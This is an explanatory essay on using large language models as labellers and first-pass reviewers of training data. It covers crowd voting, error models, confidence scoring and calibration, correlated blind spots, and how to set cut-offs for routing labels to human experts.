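# Language models as first reviewers of labelled data: uncertainty estimates, routing to human experts, and shared blind spots

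## What changes when one model both labels data and checks the labels?

Labelled data is a collection of items, such as forum posts, images or medical notes, each with a label identifying what it is. Developers use this data to train and test machine-learning systems. If labels are wrong, a system learns mistakes in training and has right answers marked wrong in testing. For years, a common source of labels has been crowd workers, usually non-experts who earn a small sum per item through online platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Crowd workers make many mistakes, so projects added quality control to find and correct wrong labels before anyone uses the dataset.

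A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can both label items and carry out first-pass review, a check of every label before any human expert looks at it. Using one model for both jobs clearly saves money, but the effect on the value of the check is harder to see. That effect depends on the involvement of many different people, which the older pipeline had with almost no extra effort.

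### One comment and ten crowd workers

A dataset of comments from an online encyclopedia's discussion pages might have two labels, "harassment" and "not harassment". One comment reads: "Thanks for yet another edit. My six-year-old enjoys pressing buttons too." *Conversations Gone Awry* (2018), a study of Wikipedia discussions that turn hostile, counts a comment as a personal attack if it is "rude, insulting, or disrespectful" towards someone. By that standard the right label is "harassment", even though the comment contains no swear words or threats.

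*Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016) describes how workers labelled 115,737 Wikipedia comments for personal attacks, using a procedure with most of the usual stages. Applicants first answered ten questions whose answers the researchers already knew. The researchers rejected anyone who scored below 70%, which removed about the worst 2%. Testing continued during the work, where roughly one item in ten was a gold question, a test item hidden among the real ones to catch workers who clicked at random without reading. Gold questions usually come from a gold set, a batch of items that experts have already labelled. At least ten workers judged each comment, and the majority judgment became its label.

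Suppose six of the ten workers catch the sarcasm about the six-year-old and four do not. The majority label is "harassment", but the split also marks the comment as doubtful, without anyone having to ask the workers how sure they were. Wulczyn and colleagues found that a classifier trained on the share of votes predicted the majority's verdict better than one trained on the majority label alone.

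Wulczyn and colleagues treated the vote as final, but other projects have experts make the final decision. For *DuReader* (2017), a Chinese reading-comprehension dataset, about 800 workers wrote answers, and 52 experts reviewed every answer and corrected the roughly 10% they judged wrong. Other experts then rechecked a 5% sample from each group of answers, and work below 95% accuracy went back for revision. In a random audit, experts check items chosen by chance, which can include items that nobody has disputed.

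Expert time is expensive. For *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) had two people independently record how research papers describe their labelling, and a third settle what those two could not. They put the cost of 72 such records at about €6,300. A cheaper design has experts settle only the disputes, a step known as adjudication. The six-to-four comment goes to an expert, and a comment with all ten votes on one side does not. In *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023) recommend labelling in batches, checking each batch and repairing it where the quality falls short before adjudication. Many projects may do less, since Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that authors often do not report adjudication or how far their annotators agreed, based on 1,603 papers on language technology.

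### Error tables instead of a show of hands

A majority vote treats a careful worker and a sloppy one alike. The classic remedy comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to know how often individual observers make errors in patient records when nobody has the true answer to compare with. Their model gives each observer an error table: for each true label, the probability of each answer that the observer might give. It also includes how common each true label is. The probability that an item's true label is k is then proportional to

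(share of items with label k) × (probability that worker 1 gives his answer when the truth is k) × (the same for worker 2) × …

*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives a small example whose numbers fit our comment if the project pays for three votes rather than ten. Suppose 20% of comments are harassment.

| Worker | Marks real harassment as harassment | Marks harmless comments as harassment | Vote on this comment |
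|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 40% | harassment |
| B | 65% | 30% | harassment |
| C | 90% | 20% | not harassment |

For "harassment" the product is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975. For "not harassment" it is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768. Scaled to add up to one, these give probabilities of 0.11 and 0.89. The model's result is "not harassment", despite a two-to-one majority for "harassment", because A and B raise many false alarms and C rarely misses a real case.

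In practice, nobody has the error tables at the start, so an algorithm estimates them. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018) describes an algorithm that computes the probable true labels from the current tables, recomputes the tables from those labels, and repeats both steps until the numbers barely change.

For our comment, though, the result is wrong despite its 89% confidence. Suppose C is a good worker but poor at recognising sarcasm. The table has one row for all harassment and none for sarcastic harassment, so C's strong record on open insults adds weight to C's vote on a sarcastic comment.

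The multiplication also assumes that the workers' answers are independent given the true label, which *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls the key assumption. If we already know that a comment is harassment, learning that A missed it must not change how likely B is to miss it. Each extra vote is new evidence only if this holds, so if B copies A, the formula counts one opinion twice.

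Human crowds satisfy this only roughly. In trial runs for *Conversations Gone Awry*, many annotators mistook attacks on groups, or on Wikipedia as a whole, for attacks on another person in the conversation. More votes would not have fixed this, so the researchers added a question about who the target was. Burrell and Schoenebeck (2023), in *Testing Conventional Wisdom (of the Crowd)*, checked the Dawid-Skene model's assumptions on seven crowd datasets with yes-or-no labels. The model fitted best in three. In the other four, a model that also allowed some items to be harder than others fitted better. When items differ in difficulty, workers' mistakes tend to concentrate on the hard ones.

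*Quality Control in Open-Ended Crowdsourcing* (Chai, Sun and Zhang, 2024) points out another limit of these methods, which is that they assume each item has one true answer. That assumption may not hold for harassment. Here, a "wrong" label means one that differs from what experts would settle on under the project's guideline.

Even so, the crowd did its work fairly well, in large part because its members were varied. Ten strangers have read different things and been frustrated by different people, so some of them will notice the six-year-old.

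### The model as a very cheap worker

The first experiments replaced human labellers with a model and left the rest of the pipeline unchanged. Researchers began in 2021 with GPT-3, the model from which OpenAI developed ChatGPT. *GPT Assisted Annotation of Rhetorical and Linguistic Features* (2024) reports that the earliest of these studies found GPT-3's labels worked as well as human labels on several language tasks, at a fraction of the cost. In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) compared ChatGPT with Mechanical Turk workers on 6,183 tweets and news articles. ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate on average and cost less than $0.003 per label, around a thirtieth of the human price.

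Other results were more mixed. *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023) reports one comparison in which GPT-3.5 beat crowd workers on one task out of three and matched them on the other two. Li (2024), in *A Comparative Study on Annotation Quality of Crowdsourcing and LLM*, reexamined seven older crowdsourced datasets. ChatGPT, at its least random setting, beat the average worker on all seven, but the best single worker beat ChatGPT on five. All these models are several generations old, so the accuracy figures are out of date.

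A less dated part of Li's results concerns repeated votes from the same model. Li counted each model as three workers by entering it into the vote at three settings of randomness. In a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, with ten crowd labels per item, the crowd's majority vote was right 91.9% of the time. Adding one vote from Vicuna, a weaker open model with 73.9% accuracy, lowered that to 90.0%, and adding three lowered it to 85.6%. Three independent voters of that accuracy should do little harm to a vote among ten people, but one opinion counted three times can do a lot. Li does not test this explanation, but Vicuna's accuracy was identical at all three settings on every dataset, which is consistent with it.

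Crowd workers also use language models to do their tasks. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) used keystroke records and a detector for machine-written text to estimate that workers had used a model for 33 to 46% of the summaries in a Mechanical Turk task. That figure counts summaries rather than workers, and it does not carry over directly to labelling, because people are probably more tempted to use a chatbot for writing than for ticking a box. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) estimated a rate of about 30% in a later summary task when workers were given no instruction about models. Asking them not to use models, and making it harder by blocking copy and paste, cut that rate by about half. The model-assisted answers were good but similar to each other. Even when answers are good, this similarity is a problem for a method that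 counts every vote as separate evidence, because ten workers who consult the same chatbot provide something closer to one independent judgement than ten.

### Three places for a model in the pipeline

Artemova, Tsvigun and colleagues (2024), most of whom work for the labelling company Toloka, teach an arrangement in *Hands-On Tutorial* in which a model labels the data and humans handle the doubtful items. Each label comes with a confidence score, a number that should show how likely the label is to be right. The model may include the score in its answer, or developers may compute it from the model's output. The project sets a cut-off, and items that score below it go to a human. Deciding item by item who has the final say is called routing, and the share of items whose model label stands without human review is called coverage.

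The model labels our comment "not harassment", perhaps because the wording is polite. If the score is 60% and the cut-off is 80%, an expert reads the comment and corrects the label. If the score is 93%, the label stands and no human reads the comment. This is a confident error, meaning a wrong label with a score above the cut-off. The same model produces both the label and the score used to check it, with no second annotator, so whatever caused the wrong label may well have raised the score too.

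A project can also keep its human labellers and use the model as reviewer. Artemova and colleagues list checks by language models among the steps before a project accepts a finished dataset. The model gets the comment, the guideline and the worker's label, and flags labels that look wrong. If the worker correctly wrote "harassment" and the model flags it, an expert briefly checks the label and keeps it. If the worker and the model both miss the sarcasm, the wrong label stays and no expert reviews it. And if the worker took his answer from a chatbot, the same chatbot may be reviewing its own answer without anyone on the project knowing.

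Human labour is lowest when one model labels the data, another reviews the labels, and people settle only the disagreements. An opinion piece in Communications of the ACM predicts that crowd workers will move from annotating to auditing, and describes validation by AI as a later stage in which humans only observe. It is technically possible to use the same model for both labelling and review, with a different prompt for each.

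### What the reviewer must get right

A reviewer's value depends on which items it gets wrong, and overall accuracy doesn't show this. Suppose a labeller gets 90% of 1,000 comments right, leaving 100 wrong labels. A reviewer that is also 90% accurate checks every label, and an expert who is always right settles each disagreement. If the labeller and reviewer make their errors independently, the reviewer misses 10 of the 100 wrong labels and objects to 90 of the 900 right ones. The expert reads 180 comments, and 10 errors remain.

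If both accuracies stay at 90% but the reviewer errs on exactly the comments where the labeller erred, the two agree on every label. The expert then reads no comments, and all 100 errors remain.

The share of all items that still carry a wrong label after the review is P(labeller wrong) × P(reviewer wrong, given that the labeller is wrong). If the labeller's and reviewer's errors are independent, the second factor equals the reviewer's ordinary error rate, here 0.1. If the errors are correlated, they fall on the same items more often than independent errors would, and the second factor rises towards 1. Passonneau and Carpenter raised the same problem with agreement statistics for human annotators, because two people who make the same mistake count as agreeing. The number of surviving errors for a given pair of models, between 10 and 100, has to be measured.

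When a model reviews its own labels, a second pass with the guideline in the prompt can catch slips that vary from one run to the next. It is less likely to catch errors in the model's blind spots, which are kinds of item on which the model errs systematically without signalling doubt. If polite sarcasm is a blind spot, for example, the model is likely to misread it in the same way on the second pass.

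Gold questions protect less well against a model's blind spots than against careless workers. A worker who clicks at random gets questions of every kind wrong, so almost any gold set will expose him, but a model may fail only on polite sarcasm. If one comment in a hundred is politely sarcastic, a gold set of 100 questions drawn at random will contain about one, and the model can miss it and still score 99%. A worker in Wulczyn's crowd with the same weakness had only one of the ten votes on a comment, whereas a model that labels the whole dataset determines every label by itself.

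## How can a model show which of its labels are doubtful?

Ten crowd workers split six to four on the comment about the six-year-old, which showed that its label was doubtful. A model that labels the comment once produces no such split, so developers need another way to get a confidence score. They can use the probability that the model computed for its label, ask the model how sure it is, or give it the same comment several times and count how often it gives each answer. They can also train a second system to recognise labels that are probably wrong.

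Each method produces a number. Even when that number is between 0 and 100%, it often isn't a probability, though it may still be useful.

### Ranking and calibration

A confidence score can be good in two ways. It ranks well if wrong labels tend to score lower than right ones. It is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the labels that score 80% are right.

The usual measure of ranking is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right label has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and a random one gives 0.5. The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. Developers sort the labels into bins by score, find the gap between average score and actual accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each gap by the number of labels in its bin.

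Suppose a model labels 100 comments and gets 80 right. The table compares three scores it might produce, assuming a cut-off of 85% and experts who always find the right label.

| Score | Values | AUROC | Calibrated? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 80% for every label | 0.50 | yes | experts read all 100 comments |
| Inflated | 99% for the 80 right labels, 95% for the 20 wrong ones | 1.00 | no | experts read none, and 20 errors remain |
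| Middling | 90% for 50 labels (45 of them right), 70% for the other 50 (35 right) | 0.66 | yes | experts read 50, and 5 errors remain |

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that the constant score has no calibration error. However, it doesn't help reviewers choose which comments to check. The inflated score would be ideal for a project that can pay for 20 expert checks and uses them on the 20 comments with the lowest scores. It fails only when someone takes its numbers at face value and sets the cut-off at 85%.

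So routing requires scores that rank labels by how doubtful they are, and a cut-off fixed in advance also requires those scores to be calibrated. Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. Checking the inflated score against a gold set would soon show that it needs a cut-off of 97%, but no rescaling can separate labels that all have the same score.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, call AUROC less useful in deployment because it ignores whether confidence scores match actual accuracy. That criticism is fair when a user sees one answer with a percentage beside it, but a labelling project can compare thousands of labels, so ranking them correctly comes first for routing. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also found no calibration results in public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet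 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. A project therefore has to measure calibration on its own data to know how far to trust a model's scores.

### The probability of the label token

Before a language model writes each token, which is a word or piece of a word, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose we prompt the model to answer "harassment" or "not harassment", and its first token is "not", with a probability of 54%. "Harassment" gets 6%, and the remaining 40% goes to tokens that begin neither label, such as a line break or the word "The" at the start of a full sentence.

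The raw score is then 54%. It is low mainly because the model might have started its answer with different words, which has little to do with harassment. The normalised score is the raw score divided by the total for the permitted labels, or 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.06) = 0.90. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) extends this to labels of several tokens by multiplying each label's token probabilities before dividing. Its normalised scores ranked answers better than the raw ones for every model and task in the comparison.

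This signal takes almost no extra computation, since the model calculates the probabilities anyway, but it is available only if the provider returns them. Sources disagree about whether OpenAI does. *LLM-FACETS* (2026) lists OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI among the providers that return them, while Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, list OpenAI, Claude and Amazon's Bedrock service among those that do not. Access may well differ between models from the same company, so it is worth checking the exact model before building a pipeline that relies on these probabilities.

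If a model reasons in writing before it answers, a score taken from its first token does not measure its eventual answer, as *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) notes. Taking the score from the label at the end may not help much either. Once the model has written that the comment thanks the editor and is therefore polite, it will give "not harassment" a probability close to 100%, whether or not the reasoning was sound.

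Merdjanovska and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They tested confidence scores on four labelling tasks: two on the sentiment of film reviews, one on question topics, and one on whether a product matches a search. The label-token probability of Qwen3-32B, an open model, had an average AUROC of 0.62 with reasoning switched off, but only 0.53 with it switched on, barely better than a random order.

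### Asking the model for a number

The simplest method is to add a sentence to the prompt asking the model for its label and its confidence from 0 to 100. This verbalised confidence works with any model that returns text. In tests by Merdjanovska and colleagues, it cost about 1.7 times as much as asking for the label alone.

It also ranked labels slightly better than token probability did, with an AUROC of 0.66 for Qwen3-32B and 0.69 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Asking for the two most likely labels, each with its own confidence, raised these to 0.69 and 0.71. Perhaps naming an alternative makes the model less likely to routinely give its first label 95%. These figures are all unimpressive, since the middling score in the table above already reaches 0.66. The order of the methods is also unsettled, because the developers of HyPAC, a routing method, found that scores from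 token probabilities beat stated ones.

Models use few distinct values when they state their confidence, which limits where a project can set its cut-off for human review. On 872 film-review sentences, Qwen3-32B used only eight values, and more than half of its scores were exactly 95%. Sending 23.6% of the sentences to people would give 97.9% accuracy on the rest. A project that needed 98% would have to use the next available cut-off, which would send 39.7% of the sentences to people, 140 more than before, and give 98.7% accuracy on the rest.

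Merdjanovska and colleagues' remedy combines the stated number with token probabilities. When a model writes "95", it might have put 70% on a first digit of 9 and 30% on 8, then 80% on a second digit of 5 and 20% on 0. The average over the possible digits is

10 × (9 × 0.7 + 8 × 0.3) + (5 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2) = 91.

This gives a much finer scale, with at least 630 different values on each dataset, and reaching 98% accuracy now requires sending only 28.1% of the sentences to people. AUROC hardly changes, at 0.67, so the gain is mostly that the cut-off can be set more precisely. The method needs token probabilities, which many providers withhold.

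*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that a model's stated confidence is more than a rounded version of its token probability. The model's internal activity just after it had written an answer explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence beyond what six measures of token probability could account for. The two signals can therefore add to each other, although this does not make the stated confidence accurate.

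The wording of the request also affects a model's confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that chat models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it. This could inflate a model's scores when it reviews its own labels. A project could present the labels as someone else's, but if every score then fell by the same amount, the ranking would not improve.

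### Counting votes from one model

Developers can also imitate a crowd of annotators by having a model label the same comment several times and treating the answers as votes. They either repeat the same prompt with some randomness in the model's output or reword the prompt each time. This needs no special access to the model, but the cost rises with the number of votes.

The usual measure of disagreement is entropy:

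H = −Σ p(label) × ln p(label)

Here p(label) is the share of votes for a label, ln is the natural logarithm, and the sum runs over the distinct labels that received votes. If seven prompts split 5–2, the entropy is −(5/7 × ln 5/7 + 2/7 × ln 2/7) = 0.24 + 0.36 = 0.60. A 7–0 vote gives 0, a 6–1 vote gives 0.41 and a 4–3 vote gives 0.68. The maximum is 0.69 for two labels and higher for more, so a cut-off chosen for one task can't be reused for a task with a different number of labels. Entropy can rank labels by how doubtful they are, but it isn't a probability, so it has to be converted into one before it can be calibrated.

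Li, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *CoAnnotating*, used entropy to divide work between people and GPT-3.5. They asked about each item in seven ways:

- a plain instruction
- the same instruction placed after the text
- a paraphrase of the instruction
- a true-or-false question
- an open question
- a multiple-choice question
- a leading question, of the form "I think these sentences are paraphrases. Do you agree?"

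For comparison, they also repeated the plain instruction the same number of times and asked for a confidence score between 0 and 1. The six datasets covered news topics, question types, paraphrases, changes in word meaning, opinions on abortion, and the Wikipedia discussions from *Conversations Gone Awry*.

Stated confidence did poorly on two of the datasets. On AG News, a news-topic dataset, 94.3% of items scored 0.8 or more, so the scores were of little use for ranking labels. On MRPC, which asks whether two sentences mean the same thing, labels with higher stated confidence agreed less well with the human labels. A project that sent its low-confidence labels to experts would therefore have left the worse labels unreviewed.

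To see how this affected the finished data, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on a mix of labels from GPT-3.5 and from people, then tested it. The table gives the classifier's F1 scores when GPT-3.5 supplied 60% of the labels. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

| How the items for GPT-3.5 were chosen | MRPC | Conversations Gone Awry |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 70.3 | 57.1 |
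| Highest stated confidence | 71.5 | 64.2 |
| Lowest entropy, same prompt | 67.7 | 54.1 |
| Lowest entropy, reworded prompts | 76.6 | 62.6 |
| All labels from people | 83.4 | 71.3 |

Rewording the prompt clearly worked better than repeating it. When the prompt was repeated unchanged, GPT-3.5 gave the same answer each time for most items, so their entropy was zero. The difference between reworded prompts and stated confidence was smaller, and stated confidence did better on the Wikipedia discussions. Differences of a point or two mean little here. On AG News, for example, random choice scored higher with 80% of the labels from GPT-3.5 than with 60%, which is presumably noise.

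Li and colleagues also read some of the high-entropy items and found sarcasm and unfinished sentences among them. Rewording the prompt may therefore expose some misread sarcasm, which is encouraging for our comment. But sarcastic items that GPT-3.5 misread under all seven prompts have zero entropy, so they could not appear in that selection.

Later tests of repetition with a single prompt also gave poor results. Merdjanovska and colleagues drew four answers per item and used the share of the winning label as the score. With two possible labels, the score can only be 50%, 75% or 100%. The AUROC was 0.57 for Qwen3-32B and 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at four times the cost of a single answer.

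Published comparisons can hide this weakness. Evaluators often compare scores by plotting accuracy against the share of items sent to people and measuring the area under the curve. If they join the few points with straight lines, the curve includes cut-offs that do not exist. Repeated sampling ranked first of five methods for Qwen3-32B when Merdjanovska and colleagues drew the curve that way, and last when they drew it in steps. They found the straight-line version in the code of several earlier papers, so earlier results favouring repeated sampling deserve some caution.

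### Five measures on the same labels

In *LLM Confidence Evaluation Measures in Zero-Shot CSS Classification*, Farr, Cruickshank and colleagues (2024) compared five scores on three social-science labelling tasks: identifying the stance of tweets, the ideology of passages from political books, and the angle of news reports on gun violence. They used GPT-4o, Flan UL2 and the small Llama 3.1 8B.

The model stated two of the five confidence scores itself, one in words from "no" to "absolute" confidence and the other as a number from 0 to 100. The third was the probability of the top label token. The fourth was the gap between the log probabilities of the two most likely labels, so it is low when those labels are almost equally likely, even if neither has much probability. The fifth added up these gaps across the models that chose the same label, so it also reflects agreement between models.

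Their test is close to what a routing project needs. Reviewers check the labels from the lowest score upwards, and a curve shows what share of all wrong labels they have found at each point. The area under this curve is about 50 for a random order. A perfect order cannot reach 100, because finding all the errors takes some reading. With GPT-4o's 77.4% accuracy on the stance task, the ceiling is about 89. These are the averages over the three tasks:

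| Score | GPT-4o | Flan UL2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in words | 60.2 | 52.8 | 53.9 |
| Stated as a number | 63.3 | 48.9 | 52.9 |
| Top-label probability | 55.5 | 59.4 | 58.9 |
| Gap between top two labels | 65.9 | 63.7 | 62.9 |
| Gaps added across models | 67.7 | 65.6 | 67.0 |

Asking GPT-4o to state its confidence as a number worked almost as well as using the gap. For the other two models, the stated number was close to useless, and asking for confidence in words worked slightly better. Farr and colleagues connect this with GPT-4o's training on human feedback, but it is also a different and more capable model, so a comparison of three models can't establish the cause.

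The gap is the best choice here for a project with one model and access to its probabilities, but the gains are moderate. Farr and colleagues plot an example in which Flan UL2 labels stance. Checking the 20% of labels with the lowest combined scores finds only about half of the errors.

### Can training fix a score that never changes?

Small models are an extreme case. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, asked Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, 1,000 trivia questions. The model stated near-maximum confidence for 97.7% of its answers, although only 57.2% were right, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55. A simple classifier using the model's internal activity reached up to 0.84 on the same questions. The model contained information about which answers were wrong, but this information hardly affected its stated confidence.

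Cacioli then tried to train the model to state better confidence estimates. He had it answer 2,000 other questions ten times each and set a target confidence for each question based on the number of right answers, rising in steps from 5% for none to 95% for ten. The preregistered plan kept only questions whose most frequent answer was right, to avoid teaching the model false answers. This removed nearly all the low-confidence examples. The model learned to write 95% every time, and AUROC fell to 0.51.

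When Cacioli put the excluded questions back, AUROC rose to 0.77. The model now almost always stated a confidence of either 5% or 95%, and neither was calibrated: answers at 5% were right 22.3% of the time, and answers at 95% were right 77.1% of the time. Overall accuracy also fell, from 57.2% to 49.7%. Cacioli rightly presents this second attempt as exploratory, because he designed it after seeing the first one fail. For a labelling project, losing more than seven percentage points of accuracy would be a serious drawback, even with a better warning signal.

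Larger reasoning models have a similar problem. Wang and colleagues sampled answers to mathematics questions from three open models and found that fewer than 5% of the stated scores were below 50%. Wrong answers had high scores too. They then trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a reward. The reward was

R = z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. A wrong answer at 95% confidence loses about 0.90, while a wrong answer at 10% loses only 0.01. That should be a strong reason to state low confidence in wrong answers.

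This training improved calibration but not ranking, because the model learns only from the confidence values it writes. If it writes "20%" once in a thousand answers, it is almost never rewarded for doing so. It can still lower its average confidence by moving between a few high values that it already uses often, which brings the average closer to its accuracy without separating right answers from wrong ones. After training, accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of problems than on an easier one, while mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

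Wang and colleagues' remedy is to train the model on examples before the reinforcement learning. The target confidence for each answer is halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's result, which is 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If the model solves a question in 30 of 50 attempts, a right answer gets a target of 80% and a wrong one 30%. The training set contains equal numbers of answers for each target value, so the model practises the whole scale. Wang and colleagues report better calibration and ranking with five reinforcement-learning methods across 16 benchmarks, at similar accuracy.

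This is the more promising of the two attempts, though the benchmarks cover mathematics and general reasoning, where a program can check the answers. A labelling project would need expert labels instead, and it could not retrain a model it only rents.

### Stated confidence in current models

Results from 2026 are more favourable to stated confidence in labelling, at least for capable models. *Beyond Hard Labels* (Wang and Li, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B on news sentences, online hate speech and reports of protests. Each model, with reasoning switched off, was asked to divide 100% among all the possible labels.

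Five people had judged each of the 3,575 news sentences as factual, opinion or mixed. For all three models, when the model chose "factual" or "opinion", a higher stated probability generally meant that more of the five people had chosen the same label. There was no such trend for "mixed", which is a weakness because experts are probably most useful on sentences between fact and opinion.

Wang and Li also tested whether the percentages reduce human work. They combined model output for every text with human labels for a sample to estimate, for instance, how much more often opinion appears in partisan outlets than in centrist ones. On the news sentences, they needed 5.7 to 11.9% fewer human judgements for the same precision when they used the percentages instead of bare labels. The reduction was smaller on hate speech, the task closest to our comment. With 150 human-labelled comments, it was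 5.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 and about zero for GPT-5.6 Luna.

So the percentages are useful, even from a model that anyone can query through a text interface. Wang and Li do not claim that the percentages are calibrated, and agreement with human votes is not the same as finding wrong labels. A project could reasonably use such scores to rank its labels, but it should not treat a score of 90% as a 90% probability.

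How well a model's stated confidence picks out doubtful labels also varies from run to run. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation*, Tichý, Marklová and colleagues (2026) tested 48 models, many of them current, on nine tasks such as tagging parts of speech in old letters, and had the models state their confidence. In one run they show, stated confidence matched accuracy well enough to identify the problem items. In another, the model was overconfident and its scores could not identify them. A good result on one task is therefore weak evidence that stated confidence will be useful on another.

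### Errors that a model makes every time

Suppose the model labels our comment ten times, with a 30% chance of being right each time. All ten labels will be wrong only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰), and a split vote will usually expose the doubt. But if the chance of being right is 1%, all ten will be wrong about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰), in which case the entropy is 0, the same as for the easiest comment in the dataset.

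Taking a hundred samples instead of ten would mostly give a more precise estimate of how often the model labels the comment "not harassment", but it would not show whether that label is right. Rewording the question helps if the model misunderstood it. But if the model misreads the comment because thanks and a mention of a child look friendly, it may repeat the mistake however the question is worded, since the comment stays the same.

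In one task, Tichý and colleagues had language models classify 115 uses of the word "like" in conversation, and the best models reached about 95% accuracy. At two low settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave identical labels in every run, so repeating the task could not have flagged any of its errors. Higher temperatures produced some disagreement between runs, but at a temperature of 1.5, DeepSeek-V4 Pro no longer returned answers in a readable format, and both runs failed.

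Cacioli's trivia test suggests how common stable errors can be in a small model. Gemma 3 4B got 36.5% of the 2,000 training questions wrong in all ten attempts. Wrong answers to a trivia question may differ from each other, which would be a warning, but when there are only two labels, ten wrong answers are always the same. Cacioli also found that the number of right answers out of ten predicted correctness almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. A labelling project can't use this measure because it doesn't already know the right answers, so it can only count how often the model's answers agree.

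Token probability and stated confidence can identify doubtful labels better than vote-counting on some items, but like the votes, they come only from the model that misread the comment.

### A verifier trained on expert labels

A trained verifier brings in information from outside the model. Experts label a sample of items, and developers compare these labels with the model's. They use the comparison to train a separate classifier, the verifier, to predict whether the model's label is correct. The verifier scores the remaining labels, and people relabel the items with the lowest scores.

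For a study presented at a conference in 2024, the research company Megagon Labs built a verifier to pick out a model's wrong labels. Of its 150 features, 70 described the text (such as how readable it is), 7 described the label (including its probability and entropy), and 73 described the model's explanation for the label. The verifier picked out wrong labels better than a score based on the model's probabilities alone. The text features matter for our problem because they can stay informative even when the model is completely confident. If the expert sample shows that the model often mislabels comments that open with thanks, the verifier can give such comments a low score however confident the model was.

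The verifier is cheap to run, and most of its cost comes from the expert labels needed to train it. Farr and colleagues left trained verifiers out of their comparison because many projects start with no labelled data. The training sample also has to contain the errors that the verifier should learn to detect, and a random sample, like a random gold set, contains few examples of a rare blind spot. Five politely sarcastic comments among 500 may be enough for an expert to notice the problem, but they are very few to train a classifier on.

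## How is the cut-off for human review set?

A confidence score ranks the labels from most to least doubtful, but someone still has to decide how far down the list the experts should read. That decision depends partly on what a review costs, which is easy to find out. It also depends on how much harm a wrong label does and how often labels with a given score are wrong, which are both harder to find out.

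### When a review pays for itself

Suppose a model's label has a probability p of being wrong, and each wrong label in the finished dataset costs L. Leaving the label alone costs p × L on average. Sending it to an expert costs c for the review, plus e × L for the cases that the expert also gets wrong, where e is the expert's error rate. A review therefore pays when

(p − e) × L > c, which is the same as p > c/L + e.

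If a review costs $0.50, a wrong label costs $10 and the expert errs 2% of the time, the cut-off is a 7% chance that the label is wrong ($0.50/$10 + 2%). With calibrated scores, the project would send every label scoring below 93% to an expert.

The weak point is L, the cost of a wrong label, which most projects would have to guess. The cut-off falls to 2.5% if L is $100 and is 52% if L is $1. At 52%, review would never be worth its cost when there are two possible labels, because a calibrated model's preferred label is never more than 50% likely to be wrong.

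A cheaper reviewer doesn't always justify more reviews. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, reports a price of about $0.083 per label from workers on the platform Prolific. Suppose those workers get 10% of the doubtful comments wrong. The cut-off is then 0.8% + 10% = 10.8%, compared with 7% for the expert, so fewer comments qualify for review even though each review costs a sixth as much. When wrong labels are expensive, c/L is small and the reviewer's own error rate largely determines the cut-off.

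The rule also assumes that all errors are equally harmful and that reviewers can fix them equally well. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues for ranking items by a combination of the chance of error, the reviewer's ability to correct it, its impact and the cost of review. For example, the label for a comment that depends on a deleted thread may be very uncertain, yet reviewing it may still waste an expert's time. The evidence for the combined ranking is thin so far. With a budget to review 20% of answers, the combined ranking nearly tied with ranking by risk alone on exposure to wrong answers. It did better on another measure, but that result depends on the benchmark's assumptions about which types of error reviewers can act on.

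### What a score of 90% is worth

Lowering the confidence cut-off increases coverage, but the extra labels are less certain, so errors increase too. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) measured this trade-off for GPT-4o on three text-labelling tasks, using the model's stated confidence. The error figures below are shares of the whole finished dataset, with expert labels counted as correct.

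| Task | All labels accepted | Labels above 90% accepted | Labels above 95% accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political bias of news articles | 37.7% wrong | 17.8% coverage, 3.0% wrong | 8.4% coverage, 1.1% wrong |
| Headlines' stance on global warming | 24.8% wrong | 62.5% coverage, 10.1% wrong | 25.1% coverage, 0.8% wrong |
| Misinformation | 18.6% wrong | 50.4% coverage, 7.1% wrong | 2.7% coverage, 0.1% wrong |

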